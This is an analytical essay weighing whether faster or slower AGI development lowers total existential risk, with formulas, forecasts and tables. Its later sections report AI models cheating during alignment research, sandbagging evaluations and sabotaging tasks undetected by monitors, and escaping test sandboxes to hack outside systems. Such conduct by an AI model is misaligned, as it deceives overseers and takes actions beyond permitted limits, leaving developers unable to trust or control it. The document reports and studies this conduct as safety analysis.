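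Yudkowsky (2006) treats the question more carefully in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted for a book published in 2008. The chapter still presents AI as a possible solution to other existential risks, and warns that people could overlook their best hope of survival by underestimating it. But his argument about order now rests on which technology would help people deal with the other, rather than on a date for nanowar. He argues that a friendly AI would help people manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology wouldn't help them make an AI friendly, so other things being equal he would much prefer friendly AI to come first.

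Nanotechnology might even make AI more dangerous. In the chapter's scenario, a well-meaning group of governments develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents and sets up defences against malicious replicators. Extremely powerful computers then spread because they seem like one of the technology's safest uses. Somebody uses sheer computing power to produce an AI that nobody understands, and it destroys humanity. This reverses Yudkowsky's advice from March 2000, when he urged people trying to prevent nanowar to speed up the development of these computers as much as possible and get them to him and a few other AI researchers.

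The chapter favors developing *friendly* AI before nanotechnology, which isn't the same as wanting AI sooner. Slowing nanotechnology would satisfy this preference equally well, as would leaving both alone if AI was going to come first anyway.

### Whether the technology could come before AGI

Chemists have disputed for decades whether Drexler's machines could work. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that a mechanical hand's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too bulky to work among individual atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build complicated molecules without them by holding reactive molecules in the right position. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use.

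Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build other molecular machines, but not that people can build fast, reliable ones out of diamond. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which chemical reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how often they would make errors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined the risks in 2015 and reported little agreement about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive, if ever.

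Ben Snodin is one of the few people to have published a probability. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he made what he called a wild guess of a 1% to 2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive in the next couple of decades without help from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 0.05% to 0.1% a year. Yudkowsky's 65% for 2007 to 2015 works out at about seven percentage points a year, roughly a hundred times as much.

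Snodin's guess is more useful here than an ordinary forecast because it covers only nanotechnology developed "without help from transformative AI". An ordinary forecast would also include nanotechnology designed by a superintelligence.

Forecasts of AGI are also uncertain, but most put it well within the period in which nanotechnology looks unlikely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, whose combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and an even chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every task. In the previous year's survey, the even-chance date was 2060. Wording matters a great deal here too. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116, although the two abilities are nearly the same.

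Some forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027, though the group's members generally thought this would probably happen somewhat later.

At the top of Snodin's range, 0.1% a year, the chance that nanotechnology arrives before AGI is about 0.4% if AGI arrives in 2030 and about 2% if it arrives in 2047. The chance would be higher if AGI arrived only in the next century, because nanotechnology would have longer to arrive and its yearly chance would probably grow as the tools improved. Someone who agrees with Smalley should use a figure close to zero whatever the date of AGI.

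### The rule for including it

Nanotechnology belongs in *h* to the extent that an extra year without AGI gives it an extra year to arrive first and do permanent harm:

contribution to *h* = chance that the technology arrives in that year before AGI × chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe

Suppose the chance of arrival is 0.1% a year and the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 10%. The contribution to the total risk is then 0.01% a year. If 10,000 worlds each waited one more year, about ten would develop the technology during that year, and one of those would have a catastrophe. The 0.1% is at the top of Snodin's range, and the 10% is only an example. Nobody has good evidence for either number, so this table uses illustrative figures to show how much the result changes.

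| Chance of arrival in the year | 1% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance of catastrophe | 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The middle figure is less than a third of the yearly hazard that Ord's estimate implies for engineered pandemics, but nearly 80 times what the superforecasters' estimate implies. Adding it to Ord's figure gives about 0.044% a year. With an AI transition risk of 10% and full protection, waiting would be better if a year of safety work cut that risk by more than about 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.03 without nanotechnology. Including nanotechnology would therefore change the decision only for somebody who expected almost no progress on safety.

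For nanotechnology to pose a 1% risk each year, the level at which speeding up development of a fairly dangerous AI starts to look reasonable, it would need something like a 2% yearly chance of arriving and a 50% chance of ending humanity's prospects if it did. That 2% is at least 20 times Snodin's guess.

The chance of catastrophe covers only permanent losses and must account for defence. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that attackers would have a decisive lead within three months might put it above 50%. Someone who expects development in small steps, as Brown does, might put it below 1%, because states would anticipate the weapons.

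The rule works best if the danger follows soon after the technology arrives, as Yudkowsky expected. If the 10% is instead spread evenly over the ten years after arrival, an extra year's delay would include a tenth of the danger from a technology that arrived in that year or in any of the nine years before. If the yearly chance of arrival is steady, the risks from those ten possible arrival years add up to about the same 0.01%. The total would be lower for a delay in the next few years, since nobody has the technology yet.

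### If AGI is the likeliest route

Many people who take atomically precise manufacturing seriously, Bostrom among them, expect AI to invent it. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treats it as a technology a fast-thinking AI would pursue early, because it would let the AI act on the physical world at closer to the speed of its thoughts. Developing it might still take an AI some time. Experiments often have to follow one another, the microscopes are slow and extremely sensitive to vibration, and the first devices would probably break down often, so useful ones might take several generations of design. Even so, an AGI that could do the work of thousands of engineers would probably develop the technology much sooner than people would without it.

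If that is right, most of the danger from nanotechnology would come from building AI. The AI transition risk, *r*, would include both a misaligned superintelligence using nanotechnology against people and a war between states using nanotechnology weapons designed by their AGI systems. Building AI sooner would bring these dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, so they are not a reason to speed up AI development.

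Suppose a forecaster gives the technology a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, expects AGI in 2040, and thinks nine-tenths of that 20% depends on AGI doing the research. Only the other two percentage points belong in *h*. Spread over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, they come to about 0.14% a year, and multiplying by a 10% chance of catastrophe gives 0.014% a year. Spreading the whole 20% over the 24 years to 2050 would instead give about 0.083% a year, roughly six times too high.

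AI systems less capable than AGI make this division harder, as they do for pathogens. Any danger from the tools that already help chemists design molecular machines belongs in *h*, but danger from better tools that arrive sooner because of faster AI development is part of the added risk of that development.

A pause between the first AGI and a superintelligence strong enough to protect everyone would also prolong the danger if AGI can design the weapons before anything can defend against them. In August 1999 Yudkowsky wondered whether any technology capable of saving the world would be capable of blowing it up two years earlier. This possibility is a reason not to pause partway, but it gives no reason to reach AGI sooner. It belongs with the risk from powerful systems already in use, which Gan's model counts against a late pause.

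## How much of the danger faster AI would remove, and when

A successful superintelligence might end some dangers, only reduce others, and take years to do either. The protected share, *f*, depends as much on politics as on technology.

### Estimating the protected share

One can estimate the protected share, *f*, by listing the dangers, working out how much each contributes to *h*, and judging what fraction of each a superintelligence would remove. This share is the average of those fractions, weighted by each danger's contribution to *h*.

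On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics account for about 94% of the combined risk from engineered pandemics, natural pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A superintelligence that removed nine-tenths of the risk from engineered pandemics and left the other three risks unchanged would have an *f* of 0.85. One that eliminated the other three but only halved the risk from engineered pandemics would have an *f* of 0.53.

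Suppose AI transition risk is 10% and falls by 0.1 percentage points for each year of delay. The break-even hazard is then 0.11% a year if AI gives full protection (*f* = 1) and 0.22% a year if *f* is 0.5. Someone who estimates the hazard at 0.15% a year should favour speed in the first case and delay in the second.

How much a superintelligence could protect people depends on what they let it do. The protected shares in this table are invented, and the last column uses the same AI risk as before.

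| What people let it do | What could still go wrong | *f* | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design vaccines, filters and tests | People refuse them, or an attack comes first | 0.3 | 0.37% a year |
| Also monitor laboratories and orders for DNA | Some states keep the monitors out | 0.6 | 0.19% a year |
| Also stop any research or weapons programme anywhere | Very little | 0.95 | 0.12% a year |

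The first row is low because a countermeasure works only if people use it. A reader of *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the United States is less prepared for a pandemic now than it was before Covid, because so many people have lost trust in health authorities. Those people might not trust a vaccine designed by a superintelligence either.

The last row describes an AI that could stop any research anywhere. Such an AI would be so powerful that a flaw in its goals might be impossible to correct. Anyone who uses 0.95 for *f* therefore needs to estimate *r* for an AI with that much power, not for one that people can switch off.

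Protection would also take time to build. If it takes three years, a superintelligence launched in 2030 ends the danger in 2033, and one launched in 2031 ends it in 2034. Waiting a year still adds a year of exposure, so the lag doesn't reduce *f*. But the added year is 2033, so the safety gain should be compared with the hazard in that year. The lag matters more if AI makes the years before protection unusually dangerous.

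### Why the danger might rise first

The 2026 essay argues that AI will do this. Some people hope that AI models will speed up defensive research while refusing to help anyone make a weapon. The essay describes two minor weaknesses in this plan. Users find ways around the refusals, and even if the leading company prevented that, at least one competitor probably wouldn't.

The main objection is that AI speeds up science in general, which could give attackers the knowledge they need even if every model always refused to help them. According to the essay, people probably can't advance biology while keeping only the dangerous parts unknown. In its example, a scientist wants to kill everyone but can't do it in 2026 because humanity doesn't yet know how. Without AI, people would probably have the knowledge within a hundred years. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, the scientist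 could have it by 2036 without ever asking an AI for help.

The essay grants that 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than 2126 without it, since AI scientists might be more careful than human ones. But the danger would start sooner, and governments would have less time to respond.

If people continue to do biology, some of them could misuse it, so the essay concludes that only an AI with complete control over science could keep people safe. It considers letting governments control AI while AI controls everyone else, but finds this uncomfortably close to totalitarianism. Biological risk would be lowest if AI went very quickly from speeding up research to controlling the world, but that would also leave the least time to make the AI safe.

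The balance between attack and defence matters because it affects the size of the risk, and therefore *h*. The essay calls this balance irrelevant on the grounds that new knowledge would raise the risk from roughly zero to something above zero, whatever the defences. Complete control is also necessary only for complete protection. An *f* of 0.6 would still be valuable, and achieving it might require much less control.

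### Steering AI towards defence

One reader complained that the essay assumes AI will speed up biology but not the systems for managing it. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* lists a similar counterargument, that an AI able to do general intellectual work should also speed up work on reducing the risks.

Another reader cited Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. If defenders get it even slightly before attackers do, they can fix the flaws first. The argument is weaker in biology, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. A third reader expects defenders to win in cybersecurity but thinks nobody can assume the same about biology, where an attacker could target the whole living world. This reader also guesses that a state with about $100 million could have made a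 world-ending pathogen decades ago. If so, the main danger from AI is that it would give smaller groups the same ability.

The same reader accused the essay of holding AI to a standard that nobody applies to other technologies. The internet has also helped would-be attackers find information, equipment and each other, and the reader guesses that it at least quadrupled biological risk. Yet a 1995 essay calling for an end to the internet on those grounds would have looked absurd. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a technology should be stopped just because it raises biological risk. It doesn't support the claim the essay disputes, which is that faster AI would lower the risk.

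One reader replied more constructively that people can choose what AI does as well as how quickly it arrives. Developers could collect data and train models for defensive work, and governments could use AI to watch for early signs of weapons development. The reader thinks this could gain a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount. Because surveillance is itself dangerous, the reader would prefer narrow systems that outsiders could check were monitoring only biology.

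*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that a few years of favouring safer technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Doing so needn't slow science down, and it is a reason for AI developers to change what they work on, whatever date they are working towards.

### Evidence that AI helps attackers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only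 the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

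So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that some of them might have finished with more time. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show the worst that the best models could do.

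The trial casts doubt on part of an earlier forecast. The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected the risk of a large epidemic to be five times higher if AI could match top virologists on a troubleshooting test. The AI group in the trial could use o3, which had already matched top virologists on that test, but it didn't measurably help the group complete the core tasks. A high score on the test is therefore weak evidence that a model can enable a beginner to do a virologist's work. Such a model could still greatly help people with laboratory training, because they are better at spotting its mistakes.

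Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. Their median predictions were that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, but they predicted that only 11% of an AI group would succeed even in 2030. AI matched the virologists years before most forecasters expected, though, so there is some reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress.

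Results from developers' own tests are also mixed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%, though newer models may already do better. On the virology test, leading models far outperform expert virologists. Both are written tests, so they can't show whether a beginner would succeed in the laboratory.

Bench skills may also become less important. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that automated laboratories, which customers can use remotely, are reducing the need for years of hands-on training and might allow AI to do research without humans within a decade. The trial measured how well AI helps people do the work by hand, so it provides little evidence about the risk if machines do the work for them.

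### Moving the dangerous interval

If the essay is right that there will be a dangerous interval between the time AI greatly speeds up biology and the time it can protect everyone, this doesn't by itself favour either haste or delay. If the interval lasts five years and is equally dangerous whenever it comes, hurrying by a year only makes the same five years start earlier. Hurrying still avoids one ordinary year of background hazard before the interval begins, but that benefit is already in the break-even formula.

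Extra preparation changes the result. If governments use the additional year to build up stocks of protective equipment or pass laws on DNA orders, the interval may be safer when it comes. Call the resulting yearly fall in its total danger *w*. The same algebra as before then gives:

break-even *h* = (*s* / (1 − *r*) + *w*) / *f*

For example, if the hazard during the interval is five times the background hazard, the interval contains as much danger as 25 ordinary years. With full protection at the end, a year's delay adds the danger of one ordinary year. The delay offsets this added danger if it makes the interval 4% less dangerous, even if the extra year does nothing to make AI safer. Using Ord's figure of 0.034% for an ordinary year, the interval's total risk is about 0.85%, and preparation would have to reduce it by 0.034 percentage points.

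The next table shows how large the reduction would have to be in other cases.

| Hazard during the interval | Two years long | Five years long | Ten years long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the background | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Five times | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Ten times | 5% | 2% | 1% |

These percentages are the same whether Ord's higher estimate of the background hazard or the superforecasters' lower one is right, because the hazard affects both sides of the comparison equally. A longer or more dangerous interval makes preparation more worthwhile.

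But *w* could be negative. If DNA technology keeps getting cheaper and more widespread without help from AI, the interval might be more dangerous in 2040 than in 2030. Delay would then help only if defences improved faster than the means of attack.

Shortening the interval is different from starting it earlier. In the example with Ord's figure, halving the interval from five years to two and a half would remove about 0.4 percentage points of risk. The shorter interval would be worse overall if rushing raised the AI transition risk from 10% to more than about 10.4%.

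### How faster growth can reduce total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use an economic model to make a more general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They begin by assuming that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, so the danger from a level is its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there. The sum over all levels is the total hazard, *X*, and the chance of surviving is e^(−*X*).

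Suppose humanity spends 50 years at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.1% a year, then 50 years at one with a hazard of 0.3%, and is safe after that. The accumulated hazard is 0.2, and the chance of survival is about 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts 25 years, the accumulated hazard falls to 0.1, and the chance of survival rises to about 90%. People on the faster path would see the yearly hazard triple 25 years earlier. They might well conclude that progress was making the world less safe, even though the faster pace improved humanity's chance of survival.

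This works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. As in the now-or-never argument, a hazard that stays above some fixed level forever makes catastrophe certain, however fast progress is. Stopping progress permanently has the same result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

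They argue that the hazard may rise for a time and then decline, as some economists think pollution does when countries grow richer. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough that doubling a person's consumption is worth less to them the richer they already are.

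In one simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity roughly a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in all technologies would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

### Where the argument for growth stops holding

That gain is so small that a slight increase in risk from AI would cancel it. For example, the whole benefit would be lost if AI transition risk were 10% without the jump and 11% with it.

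The model's basic result applies when every technology and safety measure that affects the hazard speeds up together. But if AI is developed sooner, laws, inspections and public institutions might still improve at their usual pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time, however fast technology advances. In this example, humanity has a chance of surviving if technology advances slowly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances faster than the safety measures can keep up.

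The result also changes if the danger is a step risk. Suppose humanity will run ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Running them in five years instead of ten doesn't change the total risk, unless hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, in which case the total goes up. The same is true of building superintelligence if less time for safety research raises *r*.

Good policy could still make speed safer in some of these cases. Monitoring waste water for new diseases protects against many experiments at once, so it gives more protection for the same money if they all happen in the same few years. Safety equipment that every laboratory needs doesn't have this advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous, and that their model is not a thorough study of it.

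Where the model includes policy, they also assume a planner who makes the best trade between consumption and safety, though they note that other researchers think real policy falls far short of this. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier draft objected that even rich states may develop dangerous technology because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, since competition is one of the main reasons companies and states hurry to develop it.

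Some readers have drawn much stronger conclusions from the model than it supports. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, concludes that people escape risk by outrunning it, though it also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth can increase the risk from new experiments. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping all progress forever, but it doesn't show that AI should arrive a year sooner.

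The model doesn't support leaving technology unregulated either. One of the main ways growth reduces risk in the model is by leading people to impose strict safety rules sooner.

### Defences that need no superintelligence

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer might reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing all research. Any defence that works before superintelligence arrives lowers *h*, leaving less danger for superintelligence to remove and weakening the case for developing AI faster.

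Several such defences already exist. Sellers of synthetic DNA can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. Public health agencies can look for new pathogens in sewage. Good masks and air filters can block airborne germs even before anyone has identified them or developed a vaccine.

The forecasts from Williams and colleagues give a rough idea of how much some of these measures could achieve. Their specialists thought that if AI let half of all non-experts make a virus, screening DNA orders and strengthening safeguards on AI models would together cut the yearly risk of a large epidemic by about two-thirds.

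If defences cut the existential hazard by the same proportion, Ord's 0.034% a year would fall to about 0.011%. With an AI transition risk of 10% and full protection from superintelligence afterwards, waiting would then be better if it reduced AI risk by more than 0.01 percentage points a year, rather than the 0.03 needed without the defences. Over 20 years, the defences would prevent as much danger as bringing a fully protective superintelligence forward by about 14 years, without making AI any riskier.

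However, the existential hazard might not fall by the same proportion. Screening DNA orders does little to stop a state that makes its own DNA or a laboratory that accidentally releases a pathogen it already has. The attackers most capable of causing extinction may also be the best at avoiding checks. Masks, filters and early detection would protect against more of these threats, but only if enough people had and used them in time. Work on all of these defences can start now and would make the dangerous interval safer whenever it came.

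## How much AI risk haste adds

Haste adds more AI risk the faster the AI transition risk, *r*, is falling, so the case for waiting can be stronger when *r* is 5% than when it is 10%, if the 5% risk is falling faster.

Suppose one AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and research can't lower that chance. Another has a 5% chance, which five years of research would halve. The table shows how many of 10,000 worlds would do well, assuming a successful AI gives full protection.

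| AI transition risk | Launch now | Wait five years, hazard 0.1% a year | Wait five years, hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, whatever people do | 9,000 | 8,955 | 8,559 |
| 5%, halving in five years | 9,500 | 9,701 | 9,272 |

With the 10% AI, the safety gain per year, *s*, is zero, so waiting increases the total risk at any background hazard. With the 5% AI, a five-year wait lowers the total risk if the hazard is below about 0.52% a year. A 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe is therefore not, by itself, a reason to slow down or speed up. The surveys and forecasts described earlier give levels of AI risk, and people have had to guess how that risk changes from year to year.

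### Guesses about how fast safety improves

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese chose a starting risk of 50%. He thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment, while Ord's estimate of 10% for this century already assumes that people put serious effort into the problem. Because only a little work had been done by 2022, McAleese chose a figure between the two.

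McAleese then considered what would affect the pace of progress. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which slows progress later. But more people are joining the field, and their work becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because they can be more confident about which techniques it will use. He guessed that these effects together would make AI risk fall roughly linearly, by about one percentage point a year.

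He also reaches the same figure by guessing that alignment would take 50 years to solve. This isn't an independent check, since 50 points over 50 years is one point a year. He rightly says that even irregular progress has a steady average rate, but if all 50 points came in the last ten years, the first 40 years of waiting would have gained nothing, even though the average would still be one point a year.

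McAleese aimed for order-of-magnitude accuracy, which still leaves a wide range for the break-even hazard. At a risk of 50% and with full protection, the break-even hazard would be 0.2% a year if the safety gain were a tenth of his estimate, and about 17% a year if it were ten times his estimate.

Binder's assumption that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year has no more evidence behind it. He picked 10% a year to illustrate his model. From a starting risk of 50%, the first year would cut the risk by five percentage points, compared with McAleese's one. Binder's yearly reduction keeps shrinking while McAleese's stays the same, so after about 15 years Binder's is smaller.

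Bostrom gives the most detailed schedule. He assumes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% of its current level each year until AGI exists. The burst of progress described earlier follows, and then a long slowdown. The table applies one version of his schedule to an AI that has a 20% risk on the day AGI first exists. The last column shows, for the end of each period, the hazard below which waiting a little longer would still be worthwhile, assuming full protection.

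| Period after AGI exists | Yearly fall in risk, as a share of itself | AI risk at the end | Break-even hazard at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 19% a year |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 3.4% a year |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.45% a year |
| Ten years after that | 2% | 6.6% | 0.14% a year |

These rates are also assumptions. Bostrom expects the burst because researchers could test the real system and use it to work on its own safety. The history of the field gives this some support. Before large language models, safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and critics say that much of the theory they produced has little bearing on today's systems. But this also suggests that part of the burst may already have happened. If AGI turns out to be a modest improvement on models that researchers have studied for years, they will learn less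 from it than Bostrom supposes.

### An early year and a late year

On Bostrom's schedule, the value of an extra year depends heavily on whether it comes before or after AGI. Suppose a developer would otherwise launch on the day AGI exists, at a risk of 20%. If AGI arrived a year later, the additional ordinary research would reduce the risk to 19%. If AGI arrived on time and the developer then paused for a year, the risk would fall to 11.4%. The later arrival is worthwhile if the hazard is below about 1.2%, whereas the pause is worthwhile at hazards up to nearly 10%.

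Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and slowing down afterwards. His argument for moving quickly relies on counting the people who would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. For someone concerned only with existential risk, an early reduction in risk is still worth having whenever the hazard is below 1.2%. The schedule supports hurrying towards AGI only if the total delay available is limited and people have to choose when to use it.

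He also assumes that the burst would be as productive after a rushed approach as after a slow one. It might be less productive, since researchers with a year less to prepare would have fewer tools and less practice. If that lowered the pace in the first 3.6 months from 70% to 60%, the risk at the end of that period would be 15.2% instead of 13.9%, before counting the ordinary research lost in the skipped year.

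Waiting also gives people time to find out how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this with a developer who starts out thinking that seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The first test comes a little over two months after AGI exists, when the developer's average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

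A developer who tests an AI system before launch can release it sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. This benefit disappears if the tests miss the faults that matter, or if the developer launches regardless of the results.

### AI that does safety research

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude, its AI model, carried out alignment research. Claude worked on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Taking one fault at a time, it searched the literature, proposed a method, used it to train another model, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic measured how much each method closed the gap between that model's original score and a perfect score.

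Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, and its best methods also worked on tests it hadn't seen. It closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while the proposals of six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours and no chance to test and revise their ideas.

Another trial was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's own process, closed 72%.

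If this kind of work carries over to far more capable systems, a few weeks of delay might achieve what used to take years. That would raise the safety gain for a short period and shorten the useful wait, much as in Bostrom's burst. But closing 65% of the gap on a set of tests doesn't remove 65% of the transition risk. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new for any test to measure, and it didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Claude, which did the research, also wasn't fully trustworthy. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of its research (2.4%). Anthropic thinks it caught most of them, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning.

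### Better behaviour that is harder to check

That safeguard is already weakening in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model as of that September. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

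OpenAI stresses that these failures come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, Astra behaves better on average but is harder to catch when it misbehaves. If its remaining faults are mostly well hidden, *r* has fallen less than its better scores suggest.

Anthropic had a similar experience when its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It found that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without exceeding its permitted limits. One fault it investigated, which it calls biased reasoning, has become less common in its released models over time, probably because of better training.

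In principle, *s* could be negative. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. If that happened, a superintelligence built in 2031 might be more dangerous than one built in 2030, in which case delay would raise total risk whatever the background hazard.

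But the danger comes from the design, and developers can choose a different one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. A delay that developers used to agree on such a standard would improve safety much more than one they used to perfect less readable designs.

### What developers did with their pauses

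The pauses of summer 2026 are the closest thing so far to a trial of delay. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks. It says the pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them for weaknesses by attacking them. OpenAI also lists tighter network controls, wider monitoring, and stronger alignment training and thresholds. According to Fortune (2026), smaller-scale training and evaluation continued after the two weeks, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

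Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments where models run during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back. Gizmodo dates the start of that transfer to early April, months before the pauses. The transfer therefore improved safety on a given date without depending on any delay, so it shouldn't count towards *s*.

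Most of this work concerned containment, which makes a model less likely to escape or do damage during training but does little to give a superintelligence good goals. The alignment training that OpenAI mentions is more relevant, and Astra scored better than its predecessor when it came out in September. Nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from the pause. Some of it came from changes to the data used in the first stage of training, which must have been made before the pause. Both companies were also describing their own work, and neither has estimated how much it lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

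However, the pauses may have delayed dangerous capabilities only slightly. If they did so in the same proportion as the six-week delay that Lifland's group modelled, a two-week pause would delay those capabilities by about a day. If the developers did anything useful in those two weeks, the safety gained per day of actual delay could be high. Multiplying that figure by 365 would overstate the benefit of a year's delay, because a company can install a new monitoring system only once.

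### Ways a delay could gain little

Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause on training. When the pause ended, developers could use all that progress at once, and AI might advance in a dangerous jump. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. McAleese worries more that cheaper hardware would let smaller teams build a superintelligence. These teams might have no money for safety staff and be harder for inspectors to find.

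The harm in catching up comes from the jump, not from the shorter delay. If a one-year pause delays the launch by only six months, the world gains six months of safety work and spends six more months exposed to other hazards, so the break-even hazard is the same as before. But if safety work lowers the transition risk by one point a year, a jump that adds half a point cancels the gain from those six months.

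McAleese proposes slowing hardware development as well, though he expects chipmakers to have strong reasons to refuse. He thinks it would be easier to restrict large amounts of computing power to trustworthy organisations. A short pause would also let much less progress build up than a long one.

Safety researchers may also need the models that a pause would prevent. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a long pause that begins well before AGI, and it is why Bostrom expects slow progress on safety until AGI exists. It is a weaker argument against a pause that lets researchers study the best existing systems. Anthropic's experiment needed a strong model to work on, but a weaker one did the research. Claude's methods also still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had developed them on. The step to superintelligence may be far larger, so this is only modest evidence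 that work on today's systems will carry over.

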